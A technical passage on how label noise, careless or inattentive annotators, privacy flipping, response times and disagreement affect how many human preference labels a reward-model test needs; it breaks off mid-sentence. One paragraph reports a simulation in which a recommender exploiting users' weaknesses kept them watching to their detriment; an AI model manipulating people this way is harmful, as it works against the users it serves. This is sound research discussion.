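Flipped labels increase the number of comparisons needed by a larger factor when the original labels had little noise. If the annotator always picks the higher-scored answer, one label is enough to tell apart two models that rank the two answers in opposite order. If 25% of labels are flipped, the tester needs nine labels.

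Flips increase the number of labels needed far more when the models differ only in the strength of their preferences. Telling a gap of 10 from a gap of 11 takes at least 135,000 labels without flips and about 41 million with a flip rate of 1%. This difference shows up in how often the better answer loses, and flips cause about 200 times as many of these losses as the annotator's own choices do.

The tester also has to know the flip rate q to measure the strength of a preference, because a gap of 2 with a flip rate of 19.7% gives the same 73.1% win rate as a gap of 1 with no flips. When the two models prefer opposite responses, the tester can use the majority vote without knowing q, as long as q is below one half.

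One direct estimate of q comes from *SciArena* (2025), which describes a platform where researchers vote on AI answers to scientific questions. Three members of the project reviewed 133 votes from the public and judged 9% of them to be wrong. If those errors are random flips, a tester needs at least 1.5 times as many votes as they would if every vote were correct.

### Guessing part of the time

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an annotator who judges a share η of comparisons carefully and flips a coin for the rest. Half of the coin flips happen to match the careful choice, so guessing has the same effect as randomly reversing a share (1-η)/2 of the careful choices. This multiplies the margin by η and the divergence by at most η². The number of labels needed rises by a factor of at least 1.56 if the annotator is careful 80% of the time, and at least four if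 the annotator is careful half the time.

Some of the extra labels are needed because the tester doesn't know which labels are guesses. If half are guesses and the tester can identify and discard them, 542 labels are enough to obtain 271 careful ones. A tester who can't identify them needs about 1,090. The general rule follows from a result on symmetric noise in *Application of information-percolation method to reconstruction problems on graphs* (2018). If the flip rate q varies and the tester knows it for each label, the contraction coefficient is the average of (1-2q)². If the tester doesn't know it, the coefficient is the square of the average of 1-2q, which is never larger.

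Identifying the annotators who guess therefore reduces the number of labels needed. If half of the annotators always guess and the other half never do, identifying the guessers halves that number.

### What agreement between annotators reveals

Suppose two annotators label the same pair, and each picks the first answer with probability p. If their labels are independent given the pair, they agree with probability

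p² + (1-p)² = (1 + (2p-1)²)/2.

If two annotators agree on a share a of comparisons, the average of (2p-1)² across pairs is 2a-1, and the average squared margin is a quarter of that. The annotators don't have to be alike. If a developer draws both at random from a large group, p is the group's average.

The information in a label also depends on (2p-1)², where p is the win rate: the KL divergence between the label and a fair coin flip is 0.5 to 0.69 times this quantity. When two annotators agree 71% of the time, (2p-1)² averages 0.42, so a label gives an average of 0.21–0.29 nats of evidence against a reward model that scores all answers the same.

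Published agreement rates vary widely. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks, reports 71% agreement between experts. In *TaP* (2025), human annotators agreed on almost 80% of 300 samples. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) also reports about 80%, but the check covered only 5% of its 1,331 pairs, so sampling error alone could put the true rate anywhere from 70% to 90%. In *SciArena*, expert voters agreed on 82% of 400 examples. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives older rates of 76% at OpenAI and 63% at Anthropic.

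| Annotators | Agreement | Average of (2p-1)² | Highest possible flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, older | 63% | 0.26 | 25% |
| *GDPval* | 71% | 0.42 | 18% |
| OpenAI, older | 76% | 0.52 | 14% |
| *TaP*, *LegalRewardBench* | about 80% | 0.60 | 11% |
| *SciArena* | 82% | 0.64 | 10% |

The last column is the flip rate that would explain all the disagreement if annotators otherwise made identical choices. Close calls and differences in taste also cause disagreement, so the true flip rate is usually lower. Liu and colleagues cite earlier reports of preference noise above 20% in many datasets. Independent flips at that rate would limit agreement to 68%, so annotators can't be flipping independently that often where agreement reaches 80%.

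The formula works only for two-way labels. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), where annotators could declare a tie, they gave the same verdict 44% of the time but avoided contradicting each other 90% of the time. Putting 44% into the formula gives a negative value for the average of a square, which is impossible. *SciArena* also allowed ties, so its row is approximate.

Filtering also distorts agreement scores. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports a weighted kappa, an agreement score corrected for chance, of 0.89 out of 1. Its developers had removed outlying labels and the samples with the most disagreement, so the score describes the published dataset, not the annotators' raw answers.

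High agreement doesn't help separate A from B if it comes from comparisons on which both models predict the same label probabilities. Agreement already reflects carelessness, so a tester who estimates margins from it shouldn't apply the η² reduction again.

### Checking whether an annotator is careful

Liu and colleagues compare two ways to measure η. In the first, an expert inspects a sample of the annotator's labels. The two-point argument, with the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, implies that the probability of passing a careless annotator plus the probability of failing a careful one is at least ½exp(-nD), where n is the number of inspected labels and D is the divergence between labels given at the two levels of care. The bound holds even if the expert knows the exact win rate for every pair.

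They computed this bound for four preference datasets, taking win rates from response scores or the predictions of existing reward models. For three datasets (PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback), inspecting 100–500 labels brings the bound down to a reasonable level. The fourth, Skywork, takes far fewer because most of its pairs have a clear winner. If an annotator produces 1,000 labels a week, a weekly check could mean inspecting several hundred of them.

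The second way is to ask the annotator the same question twice. Let δ/2 be the probability that a careful annotator gives a different answer the second time. The two answers agree with probability

1/2 + η(1-δ)/2.

The following numbers are for telling a fully careful annotator from one who is careful 80% of the time, with an error of 5%.

| Method | Pairs that split 60–40 | Pairs that split 95–5 |
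|---|---|---|
| Inspection with known win rates | about 6,500 | about 110 |
| Comparison with one expert's labels | about 170,000 | about 190 |
| Same question twice, δ = 0.02 | 50 | 50 |

On close calls, even a careful annotator often disagrees with the expert, so a disagreement is weak evidence of carelessness. Repeating questions to the same annotator avoids this problem if people remember or reproduce their own preferences. Liu and colleagues also use a two-point argument to show that any estimate of η from repeated questions has an expected error at least of order 1/((1-δ)√n), so halving this bound takes four times as many repeats.

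The advantage depends on δ being small, and Liu and colleagues assume values such as 0.02 instead of measuring them. In their model, a 60–40 split mostly reflects differences between people. If it instead reflects random variation each time a person answers, even a perfectly careful annotator repeats the same choice only 52% of the time. A repeat check would then wrongly flag careful annotators as careless on hard questions.

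The formula also accounts for carelessness only in the first answer. If the annotator is just as likely to guess the second time, independently of the first, η² replaces η. With δ = 0, 90% agreement then means that the annotator is careful 89% of the time, rather than the 80% given by the original formula.

### How often annotators reverse themselves

*SciArena*'s experts judged some comparisons again after at least two weeks and gave the same verdict 94% of the time. People were much less consistent in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), where they compared chatbot answers written with and without access to personal information about them. Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 51 of them, or 68%. They repeated 74% of the choices they had first marked "much better" and 59% of those they had marked "slightly better". These rates are imprecise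 because there were only ten participants, and a repeat that ended in a tie would also count as a change.

If all these annotators were fully careful, δ would be 0.12 in the first case and 0.64 in the second, and the 50 repeats in the table would rise to about 120 and 1,900. A developer therefore has to measure how often careful annotators repeat their own answers on the task before using repeats to judge whether someone is careful.

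If answers are independent, two randomly chosen annotators can't be expected to agree with each other more often than annotators, on average, agree with themselves when they judge the same comparisons twice. Measured self-agreement can be too high if people remember their earlier answers.

### Labels without a stable preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many labels don't express a preference the annotator held before being asked. They draw on sixty years of survey research, in which people gave opinions on subjects they had no view about and changed their answers when the wording changed.

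Ghafouri and colleagues examined ratings on a 100-point scale in PRISM, a dataset of conversations with chatbots. They found 44 cases in which the same person rated an identical exchange at least 15 points apart. One annotator rated a greeting and its routine reply 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They classified 57% of the 44 cases as "non-attitudes", where the content gave no basis for a preference, and another 32% as preferences constructed on the spot, such as scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. These percentages apply only to cases selected for being inconsistent, not to all labels.

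In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, annotators gave two prompts with the same meaning scores more than 30 points apart in 17% of cases. One annotator rated a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0. Ratings can change without reversing a comparison, so these figures don't measure how often comparisons reverse.

When an annotator has no real preference between two answers (a non-attitude), their choice has the same effect on the test as a random guess. A preference that depends on wording is harder to handle, because it isn't random with respect to the answers. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a person who picks one answer in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth learning, but they object to treating weak preferences, non-attitudes and wording effects as the same kind of noise.

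They also found that annotators with above-median inconsistency rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average. Filtering out highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. These results conflict with the assumption that errors are equally likely in both directions, but they don't prove that inconsistency causes lower harm ratings or that the filtered verdicts are better.

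One-sided errors can make a majority vote give the wrong answer. Suppose 55% of careful annotators would call a prompt harmful, but a fifth of those "harmful" labels are recorded as "harmless" and no errors go the other way. Only 44% of the recorded labels are then "harmful", and with enough labels the majority is almost certain to be "harmless". A tester who knows the error rate in each direction can correct for this, but not by assuming the two rates are equal.

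### Flipping labels on purpose

Developers may also flip labels deliberately to protect annotators' privacy. Under differential privacy at level ε, changing one person's data can change the probability of any output by at most a factor of exp(ε), apart from a small allowance for failure in some versions. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, name randomised response as a standard way to protect labels. Each label is flipped with a probability that makes the true label exp(ε) times as likely as the false one:

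q = 1/(1 + exp(ε)).

The factor 1-2q is then tanh(ε/2). At privacy level ε = 1, the flip rate q is 27%, and the tester needs at least 4.7 times as many comparisons. For opposite verdicts with a gap of 0.2, that means about 1,270 comparisons instead of 271. The multiplier is about 17 at ε = 0.5 and about 400 at ε = 0.1.

Pensia and colleagues study tests of this kind, in which each person randomises their data before a central server receives it. The developer never has to see anyone's true label, but the added noise makes each comparison less informative.

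Cho and Sun consider a developer who holds the original data and adds noise while training the reward model. Their guarantee covers the whole record, including the prompt and both answers, because a prompt about someone's illness can reveal more than the label does. For linear reward models with d features and a fixed penalty weight, they prove that every private method has a worst-case expected shortfall of at least order

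max{ d/n, min{ 1/(nε), d/(n²ε²) } },

ignoring logarithmic factors. This holds for ε up to 1 and n above a constant times d.

The first term is the usual statistical error. The second comes from a two-point argument in which two worlds differ only on one rare kind of prompt, which makes up about one in d prompts. If the reward gap on that kind of prompt is c, changing about nc/d labels turns data from one world into data from the other. Each change can alter the output's odds by a factor of at most exp(ε), so the two worlds stay hard to tell apart until nεc/d reaches a constant. A gap of about d/(nε) can therefore go undetected. For small gaps, the shortfall is proportional to the gap squared times the prompt's frequency, which gives d/(n²ε²). For large gaps, it grows linearly with the gap, which gives 1/(nε).

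Cho and Sun's own method has an upper bound of order d/n + d/(n²ε²). The second term, which comes from privacy, shrinks faster than the first, which is the statistical error, and becomes smaller than it once n exceeds 1/ε². With randomised response, the multiplier stays the same however many labels the developer collects.

In simulations with seven features and 1,000 comparisons, the average shortfall was about 0.043 at privacy level 1 and 0.020 at level 2, so the stronger privacy at level 1 roughly doubled it. The theory suggests that this form of privacy should add almost nothing to the shortfall at level 1 after a few comparisons, but it omits constants that matter in the simulations.

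### More labels per pair or more pairs

With a fixed budget, a developer can ask several people about each pair or collect every label on a new pair. For two known models, the 271 labels could come from one pair or from 271 equally informative ones. But repeating pairs loses information if the developer keeps only the majority verdict. Three labels with a small margin m give a majority verdict with a margin of about 1.5m, which carries 2.25 times the information of one label rather than three times. At a gap of 0.2, matching 271 separate labels takes about 120 majority verdicts, or 360 labels.

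*ResponseRank* (2025) describes MultiPref, a dataset with four labels for each of 10,461 pairs, two from experts and two from crowdworkers. The dataset's official summary gives only the majority verdict for each pair, so it omits the difference between a 4–0 vote and a 3–1 vote, even though the 4–0 vote is stronger evidence.

Repeated labels make it possible to measure agreement, and they save money when new pairs are expensive. In *GDPval*, a professional took 404 minutes on average to produce the human work for a task, and grading a comparison took another 109, so a second opinion takes about a fifth as much time as producing and grading a new pair. When a language model writes both answers in seconds, it is usually better to buy new pairs for training, because they also cover more features.

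Using new pairs also protects against mistakes that annotators share. Suppose that on 10% of pairs, a misleading detail reverses which response every annotator tends to prefer. A tester who uses only one pair has a 10% chance of picking a misleading one, and more labels on that pair cannot reduce the error below 10%. If every label comes from a new pair, these reversals have the same effect as a flip rate of 10%, and about 420 labels reduce the error to 5%.

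Labelling new pairs doesn't help if annotators' mistakes favour the same model on all of them. *SciArena* reports that users of another platform, Search Arena, tended to prefer answers with more citations, even when the citations didn't support the claims. If model A rewards the number of citations and model B rewards only accurate ones, labels from such users favour A. At a gap of 0.2, a shared bias of more than five percentage points reverses the result.

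Agreement can't reveal a shared mistake among AI annotators, just as it couldn't among the clinicians who rated answers for OpenAI. In *TaP*, language models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, compared with almost 80% for people. The formula for independent labels gives a larger average margin for the models, but they may agree because they make the same errors. To detect a shared error, the developer needs evidence that doesn't depend on the same judgment, such as a check of whether the citations support the claims.

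## Annotators who miss the difference that matters

An annotator can read two answers carefully, record the choice correctly and still overlook what makes one of them better. Suppose two answers to a medical question are equally fluent, but one recommends a dangerous dose. Annotators who don't know the safe dose choose almost at random, so their labels make the two answers look about equally good.

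Xing models this situation in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*. The log-odds that an annotator picks the first answer are

b + βg.

Here g is the true reward gap, the gap the annotator would see after taking in all the relevant information. The precision β multiplies this gap, as before, but β can now differ from pair to pair. The default tendency b covers influences that don't depend on the gap, such as the answers' order or format. When b = 0 and β = 1 for every pair, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

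### Close answers and hidden differences

A nearly even split can arise because the answers are close (g is small) or because the difference between them is hidden (g is large but β is small). If b = 0, the labels depend only on the product βg. To tell a gap of g from a gap of -g with error e, a tester therefore needs

n ≥ 4(1-2e)²/(β²g²).

This is the small-gap form of Pinsker's bound, with βg in place of g. For an error of 5%, the bound gives a minimum of 81 labels when an attentive annotator with a precision of 1 compares answers with a gap of 0.2. The minimum is also 81 for a precision of 0.1 and a gap of 2, and the majority vote needs 271 labels in both cases. If annotators with a precision of 1 compared the answers with the gap of 2, the majority vote would need only three labels, so missing the difference raises the number of labels needed about 90-fold.

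A wrong verdict also loses more reward when the difference is hidden. Choosing the worse of the two close answers loses 0.2 units, while choosing the answer with the dangerous dose loses 2.

### Where the formula comes from

The model draws on rational inattention, an economic theory in which people weigh the benefit of a better choice against the effort of learning more. In Xing's version, each nat of information about the evidence reduces the annotator's payoff by a fixed amount. The best strategy makes the log-odds equal to a default plus the difference in payoff divided by that amount. Precision is therefore one over the amount, so doubling the amount halves precision.

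Xing describes the formula as "motivated by rather than derived from" this result. The theory gives choice probabilities for one state of the evidence, while the probability of a label averages over all the states the annotator considers possible. The theory's formula also fails if the annotator knows in advance that one answer is better, because the annotator then needs no information and always picks that answer.

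The formula is exact only when the evidence is fixed, the annotator doesn't know it beforehand, and the probabilities are conditional on it. The default then depends on the annotator's prior beliefs and on how hard information is to get. The general model lets each pair have any default and any precision, so it can fit more patterns of labels than the theory allows. It also combines attention, effort and skill into one number, β.

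### Why an even split can be uninformative

When the precision β is known and there is no default, a label's Fisher information about the size of the gap is β²p(1-p). For a given β, this is largest when the answers are evenly matched. But a low precision can reduce β² by much more than the more even split raises p(1-p). At a gap of 2, annotators with a precision of 0.1 split 55–45 and annotators with a precision of 1 split 88–12. Each label from the more precise annotators carries 42 times as much information.

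In the extreme case, both β and b are zero and every label is a fair coin flip. The label then has an entropy of 0.69 nats, the maximum for two outcomes, but carries no information about the answers. If the gap is equally likely to be 2 or -2, a label from an annotator with a precision of 0.1 gives 0.005 nats of information about which value is correct. A label from an annotator with a precision of 1 gives 0.33 nats.

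Methods that choose new comparisons by looking for evenly split labels may therefore waste comparisons on pairs that annotators can't judge. Xing also uses Fano's method to show that choosing pairs adaptively doesn't remove the limit, because at low precision each label still contributes only on the order of β² nats of information.

### Three unknowns and one observable number

So far the tester has known β and b. If both are unknown, a 55% win rate for the first answer has many explanations:

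| Explanation | True gap g | Precision β | Default b |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first answer is slightly better | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| It is much better, but the difference is hidden | 2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| The answers are equally good, but the first looks better | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| The first answer is much worse, but looks better | -2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

All four rows give log-odds of 0.2. If reward model A corresponds to the second row and reward model B to the fourth, they favour opposite answers but predict the same label probabilities, so the labels cannot tell them apart, however many are collected. An influence unrelated to quality also outweighs the true gap in the misleading labels on rare prompts that Gaikwad describes.

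For any observed log-odds, rewards and precisions, setting each pair's default to its observed log-odds minus βg makes the model fit the data perfectly. This requires every pair to have its own default, which the underlying theory doesn't allow.

The Fisher information shows the same problem for small changes. Write s = b + βg for the log-odds. One label carries p(1-p) units of information about s, and it depends on b, g and β only through s. A small change in b changes s by the same amount, a change in g changes s by β times as much, and a change in β changes s by g times as much. With v = (1, β, g), the information matrix for the three unknowns is

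p(1-p) v vᵀ.

Every row of this matrix is a multiple of v, so its rank is one, and a label gives information about only one combination of the three unknowns. For example, raising the gap from 2 to 2.2 and lowering the precision from 0.1 to 0.091 has no effect on the labels. More labels on the same pair scale up the matrix but leave its rank at one.

Some of the ambiguity disappears if all defaults are zero. Because β can't be negative, the majority on each pair then shows which answer is better, though not by how much. A developer can remove a preference for whichever answer comes first by showing each pair in both orders, since that default changes sign when the answers are swapped.

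A preference for a familiar format is harder to remove because it stays with the answer wherever the answer is shown. Suppose precision, β, is the same for all pairs and each answer has a fixed amount of surface appeal. The Bradley–Terry model then fits the labels exactly, with each answer's score equal to its appeal plus β times its true reward. The quality of the fit therefore doesn't reveal the bias, but the scores rank the worse answer higher whenever its extra appeal exceeds β times the true reward gap.

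### When every majority is right and the ranking is wrong

Precision that varies between pairs can mislead a reward model even without defaults. Xing gives an example with three answers, here called X, Y and Z, whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0. With one choice of scale, the numbers are:

| Comparison | True gap | Precision | Log-odds | Better answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X against Y | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 52.5% |
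| X against Z | 2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| Y against Z | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 62.2% |

The better answer wins the majority in all three comparisons. But no set of scores reproduces these log-odds, because the gaps from X to Y and from Y to Z add up to 0.6, while the direct comparison of X and Z gives 0.1.

Xing proves that scores exist exactly when the log-odds around every cycle of comparisons sum to zero, counting a comparison as negative when the cycle crosses it backwards. If scores exist, each one enters the sum once with a plus and once with a minus, so the total is zero. Conversely, if all cycles sum to zero, we can set one answer's score to zero and find every other score by adding log-odds along any path to it. All paths give the same score, because two paths with different totals would form a cycle with a nonzero sum. Equal precision on all pairs satisfies the condition, but varying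 precision usually violates it. Xing found cyclic patterns of this kind in real votes on chatbots, though inattention may not be their cause.

A developer can still fit a Bradley–Terry model to such data. The fit matches each answer's expected number of wins to its actual number. Set Z's score to zero and let x and y be the scores of X and Y. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often and the log-odds are small, the scores satisfy

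2x - y = 0.2 and 2y - x = 0.4,

which gives x = 0.27 and y = 0.33. The fitted reward model ranks Y above X, although X is the best answer and beats Y directly. Y's advantage comes from its easily noticed superiority to Z, which gives it the most wins overall.

More data makes this mistake more likely. With about 4,900 labels divided equally among the three pairs, the fitted model has a 95% chance of ranking Y above X. Yet a majority of the roughly 1,600 labels that compare X and Y directly will correctly favor X 98% of the time. If the developer has annotators compare Y with Z less than a third as often as each of the other pairs, the fitted model ranks X first instead.

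### Any behaviour fits any preference

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a broader result. It describes a person by a reward function and a planner, whatever process turns rewards into actions. An observer who knows exactly what the person would do in every situation tries to work out both.

For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that turns that reward function into that behaviour. The simplest one ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward function. If an AI system picks one that fits the behaviour and acts on it, there is no guarantee that its loss will be below half of the worst possible loss.

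When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists often prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of an explanation of someone's behaviour by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. They found that this measure favours absurd explanations, such as that the person wants nothing and acts by reflex, or wants only to do exactly what they do at each moment. Each adds only a few instructions to a description of the behaviour, and a correct explanation can't be much shorter than that description because it also has to reproduce the behaviour.

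Simplicity doesn't even distinguish a reward function from its opposite. Suppose a short program describes a person who wants good answers and usually picks them. A program that reverses the sign of the rewards, then has the planner reverse it back, is only slightly longer, and it describes a person who wants bad answers but usually picks good ones.

Program length depends on the programming language, so these results assume a language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any explanation people would consider reasonable is longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify many human biases in detail.

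### Assumptions about people and audited labels

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring preferences requires "normative assumptions" about what people want or how rational they are, which can't come from observing behaviour. People often agree about what someone else wants, so they must already share such assumptions. Xing's rule that precision can't be negative is one of them, since it excludes annotators who systematically choose what they believe is worse. The much stronger assumption that all pairs have the same precision and no default is enough to recover all the rewards up to a common factor, but it is false in the medical example.

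Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, compare normative assumptions to labelled data points in a problem where most of the data has no labels. They also warn that an AI system can use what it learns about people's irrationality against them. In their simulation, users finished about 77% of the videos from a recommender that had information on their preferences and weaknesses, and about 46% from one that always picked the video they would value most. On average, watching the first recommender's videos left users worse off than doing something else, while watching the second's left them better off. The simulation gave preferences and weaknesses equal influence on viewing, so it illustrates the danger but doesn't measure how large it is.

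Audited labels provide assumptions of this kind directly. A developer asks experts to establish the true gap on some pairs, for instance by checking the dose, and then observes how ordinary annotators label them. If precision and default are the same for all pairs, enough labels on two pairs with different known gaps will identify both values. This can take many labels. Even when the true gap is 2 and the default is known to be zero, telling a precision of 0.1 from a precision of zero with an error of 5% takes about 1,080.

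Audits also have to cover the kinds of difference that matter. Annotators who notice arithmetic mistakes may miss a dangerous dose, so their precision on one kind of pair doesn't transfer to the other. Checking annotators for consistency, as Ghafouri and colleagues do, can't replace an expert's verdict, because annotators contradict themselves equally often under any two explanations that give the same label probabilities on every repetition.

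### What response times add

The time an annotator takes can provide information that the label doesn't. The usual model is drift diffusion, in which evidence accumulates with random noise until it reaches one of two boundaries, a or -a, and triggers a choice. The reward gap sets the average speed, or drift. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use two standard formulas for this model:

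- the first answer wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(-2ag));
- the average decision time is a·tanh(ag)/g.

The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with a precision of 2a, so win rates determine the product ag. Dividing the win rate minus the loss rate by the average time gives the ratio g/a. Multiplying the product by the ratio gives g², and the majority choice gives the sign of the gap g.

For example, a precision of 1 and a gap of 0.2 produce the same 55–45 split as a precision of 0.1 and a gap of 2. But in this model the decision takes 100 times as long in the first case, because in the second case the annotator stops after gathering very little evidence.

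Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that choices and response times together identify the scale of people's preferences even when the boundary is unknown, provided everyone has the same boundary. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) finds that labels alone are not always enough for a learner to adapt to a new person from a few examples, but that adding response times solves the problem in a drift-diffusion model with fixed boundaries.

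These results assume that the true gap sets the drift. This is reasonable for an annotator who could see the difference but stops too soon. But an annotator who doesn't know the safe dose gathers little evidence from an answer that gives a dangerous one, however long they read. Their drift is as slow as it would be for two close answers, and their choices and response times look the same too. Researchers can therefore use response times to detect haste, but not to detect a difference the annotator can't see.

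Response times could be especially useful for measuring large gaps between answers. If the drift-diffusion model holds exactly and the tester knows the boundary and the reading time, telling a gap of 10 from a gap of 11 at a precision of 1 takes about 230 decision times, compared with at least 135,000 labels. Sawarni and colleagues prove a general version of this result for linear rewards. The variance of the estimates grows exponentially with the size of the rewards when the learner uses only choices, but linearly when it also uses response times. Their image experiment used real prompts and pictures but simulated choices and response times.

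### Response times in real data

Xing analysed an earlier experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true gap between the two bars' distances from the target is known. Average response time fell from 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest gap. A response time carried 0.035 bits of information about the size of the gap, while the choice itself carried 0.0001 bits. Precision differed between people by a factor of six. At a gap of one step, a majority vote with a 5% error rate would need about 50 choices from the least precise person but three from the most precise.

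Participants also tended to choose the bar they looked at longer. Looking at one bar for a second longer went with an increase of 0.91 in the log-odds of choosing it, almost as much as a one-step improvement in the bar itself. This may reflect a default tendency, or people may look longer at what they are about to choose. Judging angles is also much simpler than judging chatbot answers.

Echenique and colleagues tested their method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller sum of money now and a larger one later. They compared its estimate of the group's average preferences with the average of estimates made separately for each person. The cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights point in the same direction, was about 0.998 with response times and 0.993–0.994 without them. They compared only directions because the boundary was unknown, so the test doesn't show whether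 response times recover the size of the gaps, which a tester needs to know to tell close answers from hidden differences.

*ResponseRank* trains a reward model to give larger reward gaps to pairs on which the same annotator decided faster. With simulated response times, it needed only 61–83% as much data to match ordinary training. But in the one test on chatbot answers, which used real annotations from MultiPref, response time was not a useful signal of preference strength, possibly because annotators also had to rate several qualities and justify their choices. Using agreement between annotators instead raised the score on a separate benchmark by three percentage points. But agreement depends only on label probabilities, so it can't distinguish a hidden difference from a close pair either.

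### Making the difference visible

Helping annotators can raise their precision, β. When precision is low, doubling β helps as much as quadrupling the number of labels. An AI assistant might point out the dangerous dose and quote a medical reference. But annotators may also adopt the assistant's verdict without checking it, which biases their labels toward the answer it prefers. The two effects are easiest to tell apart on items that the assistant gets wrong.

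In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind by asking people to check the accuracy of sentences written by an AI system. On 280 sentences the assistant was unsure about, unaided raters were right 69.3% of the time. Showing them search results and quoted evidence raised this to 73.3%. If all the sentences were equally hard and raters' mistakes were independent, that improvement would mean a majority verdict needed over a third fewer ratings to reach the same accuracy.

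With this evidence, raters' accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the assistant had judged correctly. On sentences it had misjudged, accuracy didn't fall (64.0%, compared with 61.5% unaided). When raters also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict, they did better where the assistant was right but significantly worse where it was wrong, and overall accuracy didn't improve significantly. The benefit of showing evidence disappeared in a later round, after the pool of raters had gained practice. In that round, raters who saw the assistant's full reasoning, verdict and confidence were less accurate than raters who had no help.

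In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, a larger study, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found the same dependence on the assistant across a wider range of tasks. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 questions, including whether an AI system was lying or its plan was unsafe, and took the most common answer among three raters. In one condition, raters saw three candidate answers from an AI model, each with a short rationale. In the other, a model divided the task into smaller questions and filled in most of the answers.

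| | No help | Candidate answers | Smaller questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all questions | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Accuracy where the AI model was wrong | about 36–37% | 20.6% | 21.8% |

The share of the models' mistakes that people corrected fell sharply, which the overall accuracy doesn't show. The AI models differed between the two conditions, so the comparison doesn't prove that the help caused the changes. Raters seldom chose the correct candidate when the model's favourite was wrong, even though they couldn't see which one the model favoured. In two of the datasets, they chose correctly in only 11% and 16% of these cases.

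Accuracy in judging safety also fell on detailed plans that were unsafe, from 89.7% without help to 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with smaller questions, but it rose on safe plans. If one of two reward models misses the same problems as the assistant, labels collected with this kind of help will favour that model.

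## Annotators who disagree with one another

Careful annotators who see every relevant difference may still want different things. Suppose the labels on a pair of answers split evenly. Everyone may be indifferent, so that each label is a coin flip. Or half of the annotators may prefer the first answer with a reward gap of 2, while the other half prefer the second by the same amount. In the second case, annotators pick their favourite 88% of the time, and the two halves cancel out. If each person gives one label, the labels are independent and 50–50 in both cases, so D is zero and no number of annotators is enough to tell the cases apart.

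### Asking the same person twice

If the tester asks each person twice, an indifferent person's two answers match 50% of the time, while a person's answers in the split world match 0.88² + 0.12² = 79% of the time. The two answers are symmetric in both worlds, so the tester only has to count matches. The smaller of the two KL divergences is 0.179 nats per person, and Pinsker's lower bound on the number of people needed for an error of 5% falls from infinity to about nine. The best test needs 28 people, or 56 labels, and the tester concludes that the world is split if at least 19 of them repeat their answer.

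Weak preferences make this much harder. For a small gap g, the match rate in the split world exceeds 50% by only about g²/8, and D grows with the square of that excess, so the number of people needed grows as 1/g⁴. At a gap of 0.2, about 110,000 people would have to answer twice. If everyone has that same gap, 271 single labels are enough to tell which answer the population prefers.

All these numbers assume that a person's two answers are independent given that person's preference. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) make the same assumption in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* They define persistent disagreement as the variance between people's average labels when the two outcomes count as 1 and -1. It equals twice the difference between the rate at which two different people disagree and the rate at which one person disagrees with themselves. In the split world, those rates are 50% and 21%,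 so persistent disagreement is 0.58. The experts on SciArena disagreed with one another on 18% of comparisons and with their own earlier verdicts on 6%. If those rates are comparable, two-thirds of the disagreement between experts was lasting.

The assumption fails if people remember their first answers. If they repeat their first answer from memory half the time, the match rates become 75% for indifferent people and 89.5% in the split world, and the bound rises from nine people to about 24. A tester who doesn't know how often people remember may be unable to distinguish the two worlds with any number of repeats. Indifferent people who repeat 58% of their answers from memory match 79% of the time, the same rate as people in the split world with no memory. With perfect memory, all answers match in both worlds.

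A longer delay between the two questions reduces this problem. The developer can also ask about a different pair that tests the same preference, such as another short answer and another long one, but must assume that the annotator applies that preference to both pairs.

An even split may also mean that people would rather not choose. Saravanan and colleagues prove that repeats can't distinguish this reluctance from indifference, but letting people abstain can. They also work out the range of explanations for uneven splits. If 70% of labels favour the first answer, everyone may choose it 70% of the time, or 70% of people may always choose it and the rest never do.

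### Why a third answer helps

Comparing more pairs doesn't solve the problem if each person gives only one label. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove this with a linear reward model in which half of the annotators have feature weights θ and the other half have -θ. The annotators then split 50–50 on every pair of answers to every prompt, whatever θ is.

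The reason is a symmetry in the Bradley–Terry curve, which for small gaps is

1/2 + g/4 - g³/48 + ...

There is no g² term, so averaging over people gives information about the average gap but not about the average squared gap, which measures how strongly people feel regardless of direction.

A choice among three answers does have a squared term. Add a third answer that everyone in the split world scores halfway between the other two. If those score u above it and u below it, a person picks the third answer with probability 1/(1 + 2cosh u), or about 1/3 - u²/9. The sign of u doesn't matter, so the two halves of the population no longer cancel. For the gap of 2, u is 1:

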